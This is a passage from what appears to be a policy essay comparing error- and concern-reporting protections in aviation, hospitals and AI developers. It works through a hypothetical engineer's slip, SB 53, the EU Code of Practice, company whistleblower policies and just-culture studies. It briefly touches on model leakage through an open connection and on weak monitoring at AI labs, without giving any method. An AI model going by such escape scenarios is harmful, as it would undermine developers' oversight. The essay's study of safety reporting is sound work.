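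The company would probably not report the slip to the state either, because a loss of control that hurts nobody is not a critical safety incident under the *California Code, Labor Code*, as published by FindLaw. According to LawAI, SB 53 also does not require companies to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a catastrophic danger.

If her report qualifies and the company gives her a formal warning, she can argue that the report contributed to it, since the company knew of the slip only from her. The company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have warned her anyway. A written rule requiring a warning for every such slip might be that evidence, so a disciplinary policy written in advance helps her only if it is lenient. If she sues and wins, *SB 53* lets her recover her lawyer's fees. Large developers must send monthly updates to people who use their anonymous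 channel, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains.

Her slip fits the definition of a near miss in the EU Code of Practice, but the Code does not ask companies to collect reports of near misses from staff. It does require them to tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety chapter, lists "accidental model leakage" under "insider threats", alongside industrial espionage. If a copy of the model had escaped through the connection, her honest mistake would have been classed with sabotage. The EU's whistleblower directive would protect her for reporting the slip, and entitle her to feedback within three months, if she had reasonable grounds to think it breached the AI Act.

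Company policies give her more ways to report the slip. Of the three channels in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the forum for suggesting safety improvements fits best, but if she thinks she has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy, she can use the anonymous hotline. At OpenAI, her slip could count as misconduct if the company considered it a breach of its security policies, but probably not if it considered it an accidental breach of its AI safety policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) protects anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". She meets that test if other teams may be using the same settings, but less clearly if she has already fixed everything. If she reports the concern anonymously, OpenAI will tell her when it has finished its review.

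### A mechanic's loose cover

The mechanic is driving home when he realises he signed off a cover without tightening it. He calls the hangar, and a colleague tightens it before the aircraft leaves.

A pilot who works for a European airline must report an event within 72 hours if it may pose a significant risk. The people who handle the report must work independently, and the airline may not use it against the pilot unless the pilot showed wilful misconduct or an extreme disregard for an obvious risk. If the airline breaks this rule, the pilot can complain to a national body, provided the country has set one up.

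An American mechanic can report through his airline's confidential system, and the airline must already have told staff which behaviour leads to discipline. He can also report to NASA, and the FAA will then waive any penalty if he meets the conditions. The waiver doesn't bind his employer, so he is safest at an airline that has agreed a non-punitive programme with the union and the FAA.

Neither the European Regulation nor the American rules for airlines entitle him to a personal reply. The engineer is better off in this respect, at least formally, because several of the AI instruments promise one. But when he decides whether to call the hangar and then file a report, he can know roughly what his airline may do with his admission, whereas she cannot know this about her own employer.

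### Protecting people who report and restricting the use of reports

The two examples largely support the view that the AI texts protect reports of concerns, while aviation is distinctive in protecting reports of one's own errors. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 questionnaire for AI developers also supports this view. The institute asked whether staff could report breaches of the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading statements to outsiders. An engineer's own mistake might count as a breach of the framework, but none of these options was written specifically for people reporting their own mistakes.

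Some of the difference arose when writers on AI borrowed the term. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts risk management from other industries for AI developers, describes just culture as "a culture without retaliation for speaking up and reporting problems". It equates this with a "speak-up culture" and names whistleblowing as a key feature. This definition covers the engineer whose manager shortens a test, but it leaves out how to treat an honest mistake, the question Reason and Marx designed their schemes to answer. The paper encourages reporting because people several levels below senior management create and observe risks and because staff may discover new ones by chance, and both reasons apply equally to reports of errors.

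Aviation law restricts what authorities, and in Europe employers, may do with the contents of a report, while the AI texts mainly restrict what an employer may do to someone for making one. The distinction between protecting error reports in aviation and concern reports at AI developers is less sharp in practice. In the United States, AIR21 also protects concern reports in aviation, and some Boeing sites had no non-punitive programme for errors. European criminal courts can still punish a mistake that someone reported. An AI developer's non-retaliation provision may protect an error report by accident, if the employer cannot separate the error from the report.

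| Case | Independence of the recipient | Line drawn beforehand | Limits on how reports are used | Enforceable remedy | Feedback | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | High: NASA cannot punish anyone in aviation | Yes, as conditions for the waiver | FAA may not use them for enforcement, except on crimes and accidents | Waiver of FAA penalties, but nothing against an employer | Proof of filing; safety bulletins for the industry | 94,302 reports in 2017 |
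| Denmark's 2001 law | Moderate: the regulator, bound to secrecy | Yes, in statute | Secrecy backed by criminal law | Immunity under aviation law | Published analyses; personal contact at Naviair | Controllers' reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Low to moderate: usually the employer, through independent handlers | Yes, though some terms are vague | Binding on employers and states, with wide exceptions for criminal law | Complaint to a national body, where one exists | Regular information for all staff | 291,458 reports in 2019 |
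| Boeing's Speak Up | Low: the employer, but no longer the direct manager | Yes, but few staff knew the policy | Company promises of confidentiality | AIR21, for reports of violations | Private dashboard | Reports rose 220 per cent in 2024 |
| EU Code and whistleblower directive | Varies: the employer or a public authority | No | None specific to errors | Reinstatement and back pay under the directive | Within three months | No public figures |
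| Anthropic's noncompliance channel | Low: company officers, or others the reporter chooses | Only a promise of "proportional" action | None published for errors | Complaint inside the company | Messages through the anonymous tool | No public figures |
| OpenAI's policy | Low: the compliance team | Partly, for AI safety policies | None published for errors | Complaint inside the company | Within 30 days for misconduct | No public figures |
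| California's SB 53 | Varies: the employer or a public authority | No | Exemption from public records requests | Lawsuit | Monthly, from large developers | First official figures due from January 2027 |

The two industries differ more clearly in the columns on the disciplinary line and the use of reports than in whether an independent body receives the reports. Employees of AI developers have no body like NASA to report to, but most European mechanics don't either; they report to their employers. An AI engineer may have better remedies than an American pilot, because she can sue in California or invoke the directive in Europe if her report qualifies, while the NASA waiver doesn't protect the pilot from an employer.

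The last column is harder to compare. Aviation's figures measure how much people use the channels, not whether they trust them. The lack of figures for AI developers doesn't mean that nobody uses their channels.

### Secrecy and small teams

If only four people had access to the test machine, removing the engineer's name from her report would not hide her identity. Denmark solved this problem for its small airlines by keeping the reports secret and publishing only analysis. An AI developer could do much the same, so small teams are a reason to rely more on confidentiality than on anonymity. This requires a recipient who will keep her report secret from her managers.

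Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle to sharing reports between companies. A pilot's account of a misleading chart reveals little that a competing airline could use, whereas an account of a failed model test may describe an unreleased model. But a company could share the lesson of the open connection, that an old settings file leaves machines online, without describing the model. Errors in the model's design would be much harder to describe without revealing trade secrets. The FAA agreed in the 1970s to keep airlines' names out of NASA's database, and AI companies could ask for similar terms.

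### Shares, licences and unions

A dismissed AI engineer may lose unvested shares, which can be worth more than her salary. If she keeps her job, a damaging report could still reduce the value of shares she owns. Under AIR21, a mechanic can recover his job, back pay and seniority. A non-retaliation promise would need to mention equity to address one of the AI engineer's largest risks, and OpenAI's policy doesn't mention it.

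AI engineers don't need a licence, so a regulator cannot offer to let them keep it in exchange for a report, as happens under NASA's system. Finlayson and Ims saw a similar problem in nuclear power, where staff feared their employers more than the regulator. The European rule that binds employers is therefore a better model for AI than the American waiver. The lack of a licence may also weaken the motive to report. European maintenance engineers, who certify aircraft under their own names, ranked professional duty as their main reason for reporting.

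Unions matter because they can bargain over the rules and tell members whether to trust those rules, as the American pilots' union did with NASA's system. Few AI researchers belong to a union, so in most companies nobody has a formal right to object if management writes a vague disciplinary policy. More than a thousand employees signed the open letter on pacing AI in July 2026, which showed that they can organise, but most engineers would still have no union representative in a disciplinary meeting.

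### Few repeated operations

Airlines operate tens of thousands of flights a day under similar procedures, while an AI company may train only a few leading models a year. With so few training runs, it is harder to estimate how often an error occurs, and ranking risks in an SMS requires some estimate of likelihood. The small number of runs matters less for finding hazards, since one credible report about the settings file is enough reason to check it. AI developers also repeat smaller tasks, such as setting up test machines, far more often than they train models.

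The novelty of the work also makes Reason's substitution test harder to apply, because the test relies on the judgement of peers. A mechanic's peers have all refitted oil filter covers, but the engineer may be running the first test of its kind, and her colleagues may honestly disagree about what a careful person would have checked. A company could still treat clear cases as culpable, such as concealing an error or knowingly ignoring a workable instruction, and leave the rest to a panel of peers.

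### Rivals who gain from a delay

A report can delay a release. If the company checks every test that used the old settings and repeats some of them, it may release its model a week late while a rival releases on schedule. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", so rivals' behaviour is part of the company's formal safety planning. Similar concerns appeared in March 2024, when TIME described a report that drew on private conversations with AI employees. One employee complained of a "lax approach to safety", in the report's words, and linked it to the lab's wish not to slow down.

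The available evidence suggests that this pressure affects what companies do with reports more than whether staff make them. Boeing employees reported the confusing removal instructions, and OpenAI employees warned about weak monitoring, but neither company fixed the problem in time. Reporting may decline later, because staff who repeatedly see their company put a launch date ahead of their reports have less reason to report the next problem.

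Competition should discourage error reports less than it discourages some concern reports. The engineer has already closed the connection and is asking for a check of the other test machines, which might take a day. A colleague who says the model needs another month of testing is asking for a much longer delay. Competition may explain why companies resist some warnings, but it is a poor reason to leave honest errors out of a reporting policy.

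Airlines share safety information even though they compete, as AI developers do. The crash of TWA Flight 514 showed that they didn't always share it effectively. Aviation regulators also limit what a careless company can gain, for example by grounding aircraft or, in Boeing's case, capping production. Companies can therefore compete and still report safety problems if they all face the same minimum rules. None of the AI instruments in the table sends reports of one developer's near misses to another.

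AI companies can also accept delays. After disclosing their break-ins about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The pauses probably set each company back less because its main rival was pausing too. They also followed real intrusions that both companies had made public, so they are weak evidence of how either would respond to a harmless slip that only one engineer knew about.

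### Easy job moves and open dissent

An AI researcher who can find another job within days has less to fear from dismissal than a mechanic in a town with one airline. In an extreme case described by Fortune (2026), OpenAI hired Barret Zoph after the start-up Thinking Machines dismissed him in January 2026. Mira Murati, who heads Thinking Machines, reportedly told staff that he was dismissed for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told her staff that OpenAI did not share those concerns and that Zoph had been dismissed after saying he was considering leaving.

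Zoph's case concerned a job move, not a safety report, but it suggests that a rival may disregard a former employer's accusation. But fewer companies may want to hire a junior tester or a contractor, and a new job does not restore unvested shares. Easy exits may also reduce internal reporting, because someone who loses confidence in an employer can leave without filing anything. The company then gets no report and loses the person who could have explained the problem.

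Many AI companies also tolerate open disagreement. Staff at Anthropic have raised safety questions in company-wide chat, and two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon's warnings. Employees who already argue about launch decisions may need a formal reporting channel less than aircraft mechanics do. But a researcher can gain respect by disputing a safety argument well, whereas admitting that she left a machine online mainly leads colleagues to question her competence. In Marx's account, employees report on one another well before they report their own errors, so open dissent may be an early stage of a reporting culture.

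The dismissals at OpenAI could weaken even that openness, as the three researchers feared. OpenAI defended its decision by saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News. It meant its trust in its employees, whereas Reason thought reporting depended on employees' trust in the organisation.

### Hospitals that adopted just culture

American hospitals have tried just culture on a large scale, with discouraging results. *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) combined a survey of how hospitals review doctors' cases, published ratings of hospital quality, and a national staff survey on safety culture. Of 457 hospitals surveyed, 270 replied, and 211 of those (78 per cent) said they had adopted just culture.

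HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals* reports that more than half of the hospitals thought just culture had helped, while 27 per cent saw no effect. Adoption was associated with somewhat better case review but not with objective measures of hospital performance. According to Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures?”* (2018), the share of staff in the national survey who described a non-punitive response to error rose only from about 42 to 44 per cent over roughly a decade.

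Physician's Weekly (2018) reports that only 25 hospitals, or 9 per cent, named self-reporting among their top three sources of cases for review, which is the figure closest to the engineer's case. These hospitals were no more likely than the others to have adopted just culture. Managers rated their hospitals' response to error about 20 per cent more favourably than other staff did. Edwards concluded that "self-reporting would be career suicide" in such a hostile environment.

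His study is better evidence against announcing a policy than against practising it. Each hospital decided for itself what "adopted" meant, and some applied just culture only to nurses. Union leaders at one hospital expected it to lead to more dismissals and other penalties. At another, senior leaders resisted because they didn't think a patient's outcome should determine the response, although this is one of Marx's principles. The national survey also covered hospitals that had not adopted just culture, so its flat trend doesn't show what happened at those that had. A comparison at one point in time cannot rule out that hospitals with worse problems were keener to adopt just culture.

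Barger, Marella and Charney (2011), in *Gap Assessment of Hospitals’ Adoption of the Just Culture Principles*, note that willingness to report can be a strong indicator of an organisation's attitude to patient safety. Even if the just culture policy is good, other rules can make staff less willing to report. A reader of Lean Blog described an organisation whose human resources department opened a disciplinary investigation into anyone named in two or more incident reports. The account is anonymous, but staff under such a rule would have a reason to report less.

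*How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?* (Tasker, Jones and Brake, 2023) found evidence of a fair process at an English hospital trust, although most staff did not know the term "just culture". The study drew on interviews with 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers, and on observation of five meetings that reviewed incidents and deaths. An AI company could likewise treat mistakes fairly without a written policy, but a new employee would have no way to know this before making a mistake.

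Broader programmes may do better. *National quality program achieves improvements in safety culture* (Frush, Chamness and Olson, 2018) reports that safety culture improved and preventable harm fell in a large group of community hospitals. The programme aimed at quality as a whole, so the result doesn't show what a disciplinary policy alone would have achieved. Denmark's rise in reports is also hard to attribute to a single change, because several happened together.

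### Research on safety culture at AI developers

Research on AI companies has so far looked mostly at what they write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that eight earned 10 per cent or less for risk culture, which shows that most promise little in this area. Microsoft received 75 per cent for channels that let staff raise concerns about its framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. On another item, xAI received 50 per cent for saying it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. Given Edwards's findings, a high score should not be taken as evidence that staff report their mistakes.

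*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding check, in which auditors would examine both whether a company has a policy and whether it looks for hidden weaknesses and error-prone situations before they cause an incident. In the engineer's case, an auditor could ask to see the last ten near misses and what the company changed after each. If the company had none to show, it would have to explain whether no mistakes had happened or whether it had not heard about them.

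*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other industries, warns against treating safety culture as a tool that a company can install. It argues that culture makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but doesn't itself make anyone act safely. This helps explain the hospital results, because staff may be just as unwilling to challenge a superior or admit a slip after a new policy as before it. Rules can still help by giving people grounds to act that they previously lacked, as the Danish Act did for controllers.

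None of these three works measures whether AI employees report more after their company adopts a policy. A survey by AIWI and Coventry University may be a starting point. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate what they say. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare companies, and respondents don't have to name their employer, so the results may not show which policies work. Its listed topics also don't include whether people would report their own mistakes.
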